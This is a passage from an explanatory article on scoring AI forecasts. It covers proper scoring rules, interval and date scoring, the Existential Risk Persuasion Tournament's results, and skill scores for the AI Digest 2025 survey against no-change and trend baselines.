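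A forecaster can avoid much of this by attaching a probability to each claim. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did so for 2017 and calculated a Brier score of 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance but not great (Brundage, 2018, *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*). He did best on subjects he knew well and where he could extend a measured trend, and worse where he relied on a few bullish experts or a vague sense that a subfield was "hot". If everyone forecasts the same questions, a safe forecast earns little extra credit under this kind of scoring, because other forecasters can also give it a probability of 97 percent.

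### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play".

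The proof that Brier succeeded takes only a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but publishes p. If the event happens, the score is (1 − p)², and if it doesn't, the score is p². The forecaster therefore expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term, q(1 − q), doesn't depend on what the forecaster publishes. The first term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by publishing exactly what they believe.

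Many natural-looking scores reward forecasters for publishing probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70 percent likely. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, they expect 0.21 if they publish 70 percent and 0.30 if they publish 100 percent, so they do best by publishing what they believe. If the evaluator uses the plain distance between probability and outcome instead of its square, the forecaster expects 0.42 for publishing 70 percent and only 0.30 for publishing 100 percent, so the score rewards exaggeration.

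Four proper scores cover most published AI forecasts. The formulas below are standard. Waghmare and Ziegel give them, as does *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024), a paper on comparing forecasters over time. Lower is better for all four scores.

| Score | Formula | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (p − y)² | Yes-or-no questions, when one very confident error shouldn't decide the result |
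| Logarithmic | −ln p(y) | Questions with listed outcomes, when the difference between 1 percent and 10 percent matters |
| Quantile (pinball) | (1{y ≤ x} − τ)(x − y) | A number forecast as a median or a few quantiles |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx | A number forecast as a full probability distribution |

In the Brier score, p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In the logarithmic score, p(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. In the other two scores, y is the observed value. The quantile score uses one stated quantile x at level τ; for example, τ is 0.9 for a 90th percentile. F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is no higher than x and 0 otherwise.

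The logarithmic score needs only the probability given to the outcome that occurred, which helps when a survey has published little else. It has no upper limit. A forecaster who gave that outcome 50 percent loses 0.69, one who gave it 1 percent loses 4.61, and one who gave it zero loses an infinite amount, which good forecasts on other questions can't offset. The Brier score can't exceed 1 on a yes-or-no question. An evaluator who prefers the logarithmic score should tell forecasters in advance, since many people write "0 percent" when they mean "very unlikely".

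The Brier and logarithmic scores both reward honest forecasts, but they can rank the same two forecasters differently. If one of ten possible breakthroughs happens, a dismissive forecaster who gave each of them 1 percent has a better Brier score than a cautious one who gave each 30 percent (0.098 against 0.130, where lower is better), but a worse logarithmic score (0.470 against 0.441). Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements between proper scores can persist even with unlimited data, as long as neither forecaster is perfect. A planner who would suffer badly from a breakthrough that everybody had dismissed has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. The planner has to choose it before the results come in, because an evaluator who computes both scores and publishes the more flattering one is choosing the verdict.

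Even under a proper score, forecasters get better results on easier questions. Someone who picks probabilities at random averages a Brier score of 0.33, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25, which even a good forecaster can't beat on coin tosses. Brundage's 0.22 therefore isn't directly comparable with a score from a different list of questions. An earlier analysis of the AI questions on Metaculus put the community's Brier score at 0.237, which looks worse than Brundage's. Metaculus replied that the figure came from a small subset, and that the community robustly beat naive guesses across all 64 of the platform's resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. A skill score makes results from different lists easier to compare by measuring each against a baseline.

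Proper scores can also fail to reward honest probabilities when only first place counts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of questions about American politics that mostly depend on who wins an evenly balanced election. An honest forecaster answers about 50 percent to each and gets a middling score. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate had won, which gives an excellent score half the time and a dreadful one otherwise. On average the gambler does worse, but if two gamblers back different candidates, one of them will always beat the honest forecaster. AI questions often share a cause in the same way, since a year of fast progress tends to settle many of them together. The winner of an AI forecasting contest may therefore have taken more risk than the other entrants without being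 the best forecaster.

Paleka and colleagues also criticise the Brier score for giving too much weight to questions about common events. This follows from the proof above, where the expected penalty for a wrong probability is (p − q)². The penalty is 0.16 for saying 80 percent when the true probability is 40 percent, but only 0.0001 for saying 2 percent when it is 1 percent, even though both forecasts are twice the true probability. The Brier score therefore barely distinguishes good forecasters from poor ones on rare and serious events, such as a large accident caused by an AI system.

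### Scoring a range

Many AI forecasts give a number with a range around it. People tend to count hits for these too, calling a forecast right if the result fell inside its range. This method favors wide ranges, so "between 0 and 100" would get the best possible rating as a forecast of a percentage test score, even though it is uninformative.

Suppose two forecasters predict the best score on a benchmark at the end of a year, and the result is 82. The first gave a 10th percentile of 45, a median of 62 and a 90th percentile of 80, so the result fell just outside the range. The second gave 30, 55 and 90, so the result fell inside. The pinball score multiplies the size of each error by a weight that depends on whether the result was above or below the forecast. A 90th percentile should lie above the result nine times out of ten, so each point by which the result exceeds it adds 0.9 to the score,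 and each point by which the result falls short adds 0.1. For a 10th percentile these weights are reversed, and for a median both are 0.5.

| Quantile | Narrow forecast | Loss | Wide forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 45 | 0.1 × 37 = 3.7 | 30 | 0.1 × 52 = 5.2 |
| Median | 62 | 0.5 × 20 = 10.0 | 55 | 0.5 × 27 = 13.5 |
| 90th percentile | 80 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 90 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 |
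| Mean loss | | 5.17 | | 6.50 |

The narrow range scores better even though it missed the result, because it missed by only two points and its median and lower end were closer. But every further point above 80 adds heavily to its loss. The two forecasts tie at a result of 86, and above that the wide one scores better. At 95, the mean losses would be 11.67 for the narrow forecast and 10.33 for the wide one.

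An equivalent way to score the range alone is easier to explain to people outside the field. The penalty for an 80 percent range is its width, plus ten points for each point by which the result falls outside it. The narrow forecast's penalty is 55, with 35 for its width and 20 for the miss, while the wide one's is 60, all for its width. The multiplier depends on the stated confidence, so for a 95 percent range it is 40 instead of ten. Statisticians call this penalty the interval score. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recommends a weighted form, which covers several ranges at once, for public health forecasts that give only a few quantiles.

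The CRPS scores a complete distribution. For every possible threshold, it takes the Brier score of the forecast probability that the result will be at or below that threshold, then integrates these scores over all thresholds. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) shows that the CRPS can also be calculated from the pinball losses of all the quantiles. With enough evenly spaced quantiles, twice the mean pinball loss is close to the CRPS, but three quantiles are too few for a good approximation. The CRPS is in the same units as the forecast, and if a forecaster gives a single number with complete certainty, it equals the absolute error.

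Those units cause trouble when an evaluator averages scores across different kinds of questions. If a forecaster misses a benchmark score by 5 points and a company's revenue by 2,000 million dollars, the revenue error almost entirely determines the average. Even when the units are the same, questions with a wide spread of possible results dominate. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) warns that averaging the CRPS can rank forecasting models in unintuitive ways, and proposes a way to standardise the CRPS while keeping it proper. Dividing by a baseline's score is more common, but generally makes the result improper. The simplest safeguard is to publish each question's score next to the average.

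### Scoring a date

A forecast of when something will happen is a range forecast that the evaluator may have to judge before the event happens. The evaluator can still score it by splitting it into yes-or-no questions about whether the event will have happened by the end of each year. For each question, the evaluator reads the probability off the forecast and scores it like any other probability.

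Forecasters rarely publish those year-end probabilities, so the evaluator usually has to estimate them. For example, 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* put the median at 21 November 2025 and the upper quartile at 25 August 2026. (An LLM is a large language model, and the Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students.) A straight line between those dates gives a probability of about 54 percent by the end of 2025. The forecasters also gave a 7 percent chance to dates after the start of 2030. A straight line is harder to defend between August 2026 and 2030, because most of the probability in that period probably belongs near the beginning.

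Filling gaps between forecasters' stated dates may affect their scores less than one would expect. Levermore worried that his rounding of the probabilities in the 2016 survey had treated the experts unfairly. In the version of his analysis that AI Impacts published, their Brier score is 0.21 rather than 0.19. Drawing straight lines between the experts' stated dates in that version gives about 0.22, so the rounding barely affected the score on these data. The straight-line method also reproduces his estimate of how many tasks the experts had expected to be done by the scoring date.

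The table below shows the whole method on two invented forecasts of an event that happens during 2028.

| Year's end | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Had it happened? | Early forecaster's squared error | Late forecaster's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 5% | No | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2027 | 45% | 15% | No | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2028 | 65% | 30% | Yes | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 2029 | 80% | 50% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.25 |
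| Average | | | | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The early forecaster ends up with the better score. Adding the yearly errors instead of averaging them gives a rough CRPS in years, about 0.4 for the early forecaster and 0.8 for the other.

An evaluator working at the start of 2028 would have seen only the first two rows, in which the late forecaster leads with a score of 0.01 against 0.12. That result is correct for those two rows, since the early forecaster did put 45 percent on something that hadn't happened. But interim scores favour anyone who expected a long wait, and a person who thought the event impossible would have a perfect score until the year it arrived. Evaluators should therefore report interim scores for AI timelines with the date of calculation and the number of year-ends still open, and nobody should conclude from them that the event will never happen.

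The evaluator also has to fix the list of year-ends at the start and score every one, including those after the event. Stopping in 2028, when the answer is known, would drop the 2029 row, where the early forecaster did much better. If forecasters knew that scoring would stop when the event happened, reporting their true cumulative probabilities would no longer be in their interest.

Medical statisticians have long had the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends, whose cases they call censored. Waghmare and Ziegel report that several popular scores for censored data, including one version of the CRPS, are improper. A version of the logarithmic score is proper. Until the event happens, the forecaster loses −ln of the probability they gave to its happening after the scoring date. Once it happens, they lose −ln of the probability they gave to the year in which it did.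 If the event happened in 2028, the early forecaster's loss would go from 0.60 at the end of 2027 to 1.61 a year later, and the late one's from 0.16 to 1.90, because they gave 2028 probabilities of 20 and 15 percent respectively.

No method can score the distant part of a timeline forecast soon enough to be useful. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to dates after 2070, an evaluator can check at most the other 90 percent before then. Waghmare and Ziegel add that two forecasts can differ greatly on extreme outcomes and still have almost identical expected scores, so waiting would not fully solve the problem.

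### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of these methods on AI questions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 169 people between June and October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of them were superforecasters, people with a proven record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts. Participants went through four stages and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The Institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast well in the short run shared any view of the long run.

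Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, most of all about AI, and that four months of discussion didn't change either side's views much. By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The results below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

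Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and wasn't statistically significant. With only 38 questions, a modest difference in either direction is still possible. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

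Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. On such questions, a person who thinks hard and adjusts the obvious answer will often make it worse. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, which suggests that much of each person's error was not shared by the others and cancelled out in the group. The evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm was weak, and it did not beat the trend algorithm.

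Participants were most surprised by progress in AI. The Institute published the probability that each group had given to four outcomes. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts). The fourth is a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The losses in the table are the logarithmic scores of those probabilities.

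| Outcome | Superforecasters | Log loss | Experts | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 2.38 | 21.4% | 1.54 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 2.63 | 25% | 1.39 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 1.60 | 43.5% | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 3.77 | 8.6% | 2.45 |
| Mean log loss | | 2.60 | | 1.55 |

The superforecasters' mean score is equivalent to assigning about 7.5 percent to each outcome that occurred, and the experts' to assigning about 21 percent. Both groups did poorly, but the experts did clearly better. The Olympiad question doesn't explain the gap, since without it the means are 2.20 for the superforecasters and 1.25 for the experts. The logarithmic score is also practical here because it requires only the probability assigned to the result that occurred, while the Brier score for a benchmark with many possible results would also require the probabilities of the others.

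The tournament's participants had some warning. *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 blog post, looks back at forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores that its author had commissioned through the forecasting company Hypermind. The first check of those forecasts, a year before the post and at about the time the tournament was running, found the real scores in the far right tail of what the forecasters had expected. The author also recalls that he and the other experts he had talked to had underestimated progress.

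The experts were much better on AI but no better overall, partly because these four outcomes come from a set of 38 questions. An advantage of 1.04 on each of the four averages only 0.11 per question over the whole set, and a deficit of about 0.12 on each of the other 34 would cancel it. This is only an illustration, because the Institute measured overall accuracy on a different scale.

Experts in AI and in climate technology both expected faster progress in their own fields than the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from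 the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. These results don't show whether the AI experts understood their field better or shared a general optimism that happened to be right for AI.

The log losses also depend on which outcomes were chosen. In all four cases, AI did better than most participants expected. If an evaluator scores only the milestones that AI reached, forecasters do best by giving every milestone 100 percent, and someone who correctly expected AI to miss half of them scores worse than someone who expected it to miss none. Selecting questions by their outcomes makes a proper score improper. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper on evaluating forecasts of extreme events, gave this problem its name. A fair comparison of the two groups on AI would include every AI question that had resolved, including those with unremarkable outcomes. An evaluator who cares mainly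 about fast progress can instead give high thresholds more weight in the CRPS, and Waghmare and Ziegel describe ways to do this that keep it proper.

The benchmark figures also depend on how wide a range of scores counts as the outcome. A range is necessary because the chance of any exact score is tiny, and a wider one would have given both groups higher probabilities and lower losses. The gap between the groups is therefore more informative than either group's mean. The four outcomes still aren't independent evidence of that gap, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them.

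Scoring a group's average forecast also hides how its members did. Suppose one expert gave 2 percent to an outcome that then happened, and another gave it 40 percent. Their average forecast is 21 percent, which has a log loss of 1.56. Their separate losses are 3.91 and 0.92, which average 2.41. The group scores much better than its members do on average, just as the tournament's median forecasts were more accurate than its typical participant. A mean loss of 1.55 for the experts therefore doesn't show that a typical expert did that well, and a planner who had consulted a single expert in 2022 could easily have heard 2 percent.

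The Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the various risks to humanity by 2100, so readers can't use that accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1 percent and the experts 9 percent. Their logarithmic penalties will be 4.61 and 2.41 respectively if he has, and 0.01 and 0.09 if he hasn't.

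## Comparing a forecast with a simple baseline

An error of 20 points is impressive if the obvious guess was 50 points out, and poor if the answer hardly moved. A skill score allows for this by dividing the forecast's error by that of a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could have made on the same date:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ baseline's error)

If a forecast misses by 5 points and the baseline misses by 20, the forecast's error is 75% smaller, so its skill is 0.75. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one exactly as good as the baseline has a skill of 0. A forecast worse than the baseline has negative skill, with no lower limit. The error can be an absolute error, a Brier score or any other measure on which a perfect forecast gets 0.

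### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is "no change", which predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest known value. This baseline is hard to beat when the quantity changes slowly, as individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found. AI benchmark scores have been rising so fast that almost any forecast of progress beats it, so extrapolating the trend gives a more demanding baseline.

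An evaluator who extends a trend has to choose a scale. OSWorld is a benchmark of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The best score was 12.24 percent in April 2024 and 24.5 percent at the end of that year. An AI Digest survey from around then had a median forecast of 60 percent for the end of 2025, and the actual best score was 72.6 percent. The table shows different ways of extending the two earlier scores by twelve months, with the survey's skill measured against each result.

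| Baseline | Predicted score | Baseline's error | Skill of the 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.5% | 48.1 | 0.74 |
| Same gain in points per month (linear scale) | 42.9% | 29.7 | 0.58 |
| Same gain on a scale bounded at 0 and 100% (logit scale) | 53.5% | 19.1 | 0.34 |
| Same growth rate (logarithmic scale) | 69.4% | 3.2 | −2.9 |

The logarithmic trend came closest, but extending it for a second year would have predicted a score of nearly 200 percent. A bounded scale makes more sense for a test with a maximum score, and a logarithmic scale for a quantity with no maximum, such as revenue. Two data points are a weak basis for any trend, though forecasters often have little more when a benchmark is new.

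An evaluator can also compare a forecast with the same forecaster's earlier one, to see whether the revision helped, or with a crowd's median, to see whether the forecaster knew anything that the crowd didn't. For yes-or-no questions, the baseline can be a probability of 50 percent or how often similar events have happened in the past.

Any baseline must use only what people knew when the forecast was issued. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of AI forecasting systems, calls for strict reconstruction of the data as they stood at the time, before later revisions. Paleka and colleagues show that web searches restricted to an earlier period can still return later information, for example because a page carries the wrong date. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that smoothing a data series can also let in later information, since a smoothed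 figure for December may include January's data.

An evaluator can also break the rule without using any later data, by choosing the baseline after seeing the result. In the OSWorld example, the evaluator could then pick any score from 0.74 to −2.9. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which proposes standards for forecasts aimed at small farmers, makes a similar point about choosing thresholds or regions by how well they perform on the test data. Forecasters can prevent this by publishing a baseline alongside the forecast. If they didn't, the evaluator should report scores against several baselines.

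### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey is well suited to a baseline comparison because it collected numerical forecasts and recorded the starting values, and its questions have now resolved. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 respondents remained after the organisers filtered the data. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the organisers promoted the survey through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Every question was optional, and between 317 and 380 people answered each numerical question.

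The respondents were not a representative sample of experts. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports that 73 percent claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80 percent of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90 percent by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction.

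The table compares the median forecast for the end of 2025 with a baseline that assumes no change from the figure available when the survey opened. The outcomes and medians come from Epoch AI, and the skill scores are calculated from the absolute errors.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error | "No change" error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
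| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 25.9 | 0.73 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 47.0 | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 38.7 | 0.98 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 14.4 | 25.7 | 0.44 |
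| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.375 | 0.245 | −4.61 |

The median beat "no change" on six of the seven questions, yet the average of the seven skill scores is −0.03, because the score on the question about public concern is so low. The median missed by less than 1.4 percentage points on that question, but the baseline missed by only a quarter of a point, so the ratio of their errors is large. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* warns that errors divided by a baseline's errors can have an undefined mean and an infinite variance, so their average may not converge as more questions are added. Where the errors share a unit, it is safer to add them up before dividing. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median's errors total 40.4 points and the baseline's 159.7, which gives a skill of 0.75.

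The public-concern result also depends on which months of polling the evaluator uses. Gallup asks Americans every month what the country's most important problem is, and the 0.625 percent is an average over several months. Using only the December 2025 figure of 1 percent would raise the skill from −4.61 to −0.61, but "no change" would still beat the forecast. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters simply picked a round number like 1 or 2 percent.

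Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, points out that a skill score of 1 is usually out of reach because some uncertainty is beyond any forecaster's control. A skill of 0.75 might therefore be close to the best possible or far from it, and nobody can tell which. The ratio is also biased in small samples. If two forecasters are equally good and their errors are normally distributed, the expected skill of one against the other, calculated from the mean squared errors of N forecasts, is −2/(N − 2) rather than 0. With ten forecasts that is −0.25, a noticeable disadvantage for the forecaster who isn't the baseline. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two scores, which doesn't have this bias. An evaluator can easily publish both, and on public concern the difference of 1.1 percentage points gives a much better idea of the miss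 than the skill score of −4.61.

### When the starting figure moves

In late December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified. A forecast of no change from that score misses the outcome by only 9.2 points, and against that baseline the survey's skill drops from 0.73 to 0.23.

For people who answered in January, the fairest skill figure is 0.62, because it measures the start and the outcome in the same way. Neither earlier number is quite right for them. The 0.62 reflects a rise from 55 to 62 percent during December in the best score that Binksmith and colleagues counted. They excluded o3's score because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the survey question allowed only one. The 0.23 is still a useful warning, because o3 had made it fairly obvious that scores were about to rise.

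The starting figure for Cybench was out of date too. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35 percent, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had tested OpenAI's earlier model o1 and got 45 percent. With 45 percent as the starting point, the skill falls from 0.57 to 0.46. Based on a few dozen respondents' written explanations, Epoch AI guesses that the forecasts missed because some respondents didn't extend the existing trend and many expected companies not to disclose high scores on a hacking test.

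The survey's greatest apparent success, a combined median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath, came within a point of the truth because it mixed two groups that missed in opposite directions. One group answered before the announcement of o3, which raised the best reported score from 2 to about 24 percent, and the other answered after it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* puts 138 of the survey's 413 ranked forecasters in the early group and 275 in the late group. Epoch AI's analysis implies that the early group's median was about 30 points too low and the late group's about 10 points too high. Measured against the best score each group knew about, skill was only about 0.2 for the early group and 0.4 for the late group. If o3 had been announced a few weeks later, more people would have answered before it and the combined median would probably have been much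 too low.

Recorded outcomes can also change. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3 percent for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6 percent, which lowered the survey's skill from 0.85 to 0.74. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from partly different tests. On RE-Bench, the question covered all seven tasks, but the final score covers only five. That score is from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and other leading models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

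A published trend model is harder to beat than a "no change" baseline. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that by January 2026 the best systems would reach 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 66 percent on Cybench and 0.73 on RE-Bench. Against those predictions, the survey median has a skill of −0.16 on SWE-bench Verified and −0.25 on Cybench, but about 0.9 on RE-Bench, where the model's prediction was far too low. The comparison slightly favours the model, which came out in February 2025, after the survey had closed. The SWE-bench Verified and Cybench predictions also assume that developers work hard to get the best performance from their systems. For simpler set-ups, the same model predicted 54 and 55 percent, and the survey would have beaten both easily.

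### The revenue miss

The survey's largest miss in practical terms was on annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together was $16 billion by the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion, even though the respondents were unusually bullish about AI. The *AI 2027* forecast for OpenAI alone, which Lifland and Kokotajlo graded, was only about 10 percent too low, but it came out more than two months after the survey closed.

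Some respondents may have misread the question as asking for revenue over the whole year, which would be lower. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion. She writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she misread the question, but that this probably didn't matter because she must have multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly had annualised revenue in mind and only two clearly meant revenue over the full year.

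The starting figure was a bigger problem. The organisers' $4.7 billion combined OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 with later figures for the other two companies. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure, and applying the same multiple to the corrected figure would have given $21.8 billion. By that calculation, the outdated figure explains about 40 percent of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year.

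Epoch AI found that many respondents were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low but closer than the survey's median forecast. With that as the baseline, the survey's skill is 1 − 14.4/11.2, or −0.29.

However, nobody could have used that exact baseline in January 2025, because the $6.4 billion relies on December 2024 revenue figures that came out months later. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion* (2025) gave OpenAI's figure, about $5.5 billion, in June 2025. Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (2025) gave Anthropic's, nearly $1 billion, at the end of May.

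A respondent could still have built almost the same baseline from the survey's materials, which gave a date for each company's revenue. OpenAI's $3.6 billion was from August 2024, sixteen months before the date in the question, and would reach $15.6 billion if it tripled every year. At the same rate, Anthropic's expected $1 billion at the end of 2024 would become $3 billion, and xAI's $0.1 billion from November would become about $0.3 billion, for a total of $18.9 billion. The respondent also had a basis for assuming that revenue would triple, because The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to double ChatGPT's price in five years* had reported, from documents prepared for investors, that OpenAI's revenue tripled in the year to August 2024.

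| Baseline for revenue at the end of 2025 | Prediction | Survey's skill | Available when the survey was open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the organisers' figure | $4.7bn | 0.44 | Yes |
| Organisers' figure, tripled | $14.1bn | 0.12 | Yes |
| Each company's figure, tripling yearly from its own date | $18.9bn | −0.25 | Yes |
| Corrected figure, tripled | $19.2bn | −0.29 | No |

The median therefore did worse than a careful trend that people could have calculated at the time. This result depends on the assumed growth rate. If the trend had assumed that revenue doubled every year instead of tripling, it would have given $11.3 billion, and the survey's skill would be 0.25. Tripling is the better assumption because OpenAI's revenue had just tripled, so doubling would have meant a slowdown. Anthropic had been growing even faster, from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to about $1 billion at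 the end of 2024. The survey materials also included OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for the whole of 2025, so its annualised figure in December would have to be higher. A forecast of $16 billion for all three companies left little room for that figure plus the other two companies' revenue.

An evaluator can also use a crowd median as the baseline, but it should date from about the same time as the forecast being scored. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025) asked the same question as the survey for eight days in February 2025 and got a median of $18.2 billion from nine people. The survey's skill against that median is −0.18, but the nine people had at least 20 more days of news than the survey's respondents. Metaculus' 2024 version of the question stayed open much longer, and its estimate later reached $29.9 billion.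 By then its forecasters could watch the revenue come in, so that estimate doesn't show what people should have expected in January.

The outcome figure is also flawed, because the companies count revenue differently. Epoch AI notes that when customers buy access to a model through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its share of the payment, while Anthropic counts all of it. The $30.4 billion is therefore not an exact measure of what customers spent on either company's models. It is still the right number for grading the forecast, because the question was about publicly reported revenue.

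### Three questions about risk levels

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The ratings rose in three. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its safety framework in April 2025, which voided that question. The median respondent had put the chance of an increase in the persuasion rating at 40 percent.

| Question | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
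|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 |
| Model autonomy rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | | 0.2575 |

Answering 50 percent to every question would have given a Brier score of 0.25, so the median's skill against that baseline is −0.03. The skill is negative because of the weapons question. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much language models could help people without expert training. A "no change" baseline gives each increase a probability of zero and gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The median's skill against that baseline is 0.74.

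Three questions are far too few to tell which of those impressions is right. Even if the median probabilities were exactly right and the three events were independent, there would be about a 40 percent chance of a Brier score worse than 0.25. The events weren't independent, because one company's progress and reporting policy affected all three.

The result also depends on how a single question is resolved. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected the weapons question to resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI's new framework tracked those risks differently, but it resolved as "yes". If they had voided it, the remaining two questions would have had a Brier score of 0.14 and a skill of 0.44 against a constant 50 percent forecast.

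### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift. They run through the end of 2026, so they can't all resolve until then, and the organisers have published no final results.

The baselines can still be set before the outcomes are known. For revenue, "no change" would be about $30 billion, tripling again would give about $91 billion, and repeating 2025's growth would give about $145 billion. Cotra forecasts $110 billion for the end of 2026. She describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure, so an evaluator should grade the dollar amount rather than the multiple.

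Some forecasts can't show much skill against a trend because they follow it closely. Cotra expects the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, to reach 169 by the end of 2026. The index stood at 154 when she wrote and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so extending the trend gives 169.5. Whatever the index turns out to be, her error and the trend's can differ by at most half a point.

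## Testing calibration when questions are few and related

A forecaster can beat every baseline and still be overconfident, so calibration has to be tested separately. The usual method is to group forecasts by stated probability and count how often the events in each group happened. The table does this for 40 invented yes-or-no forecasts by one person.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
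|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

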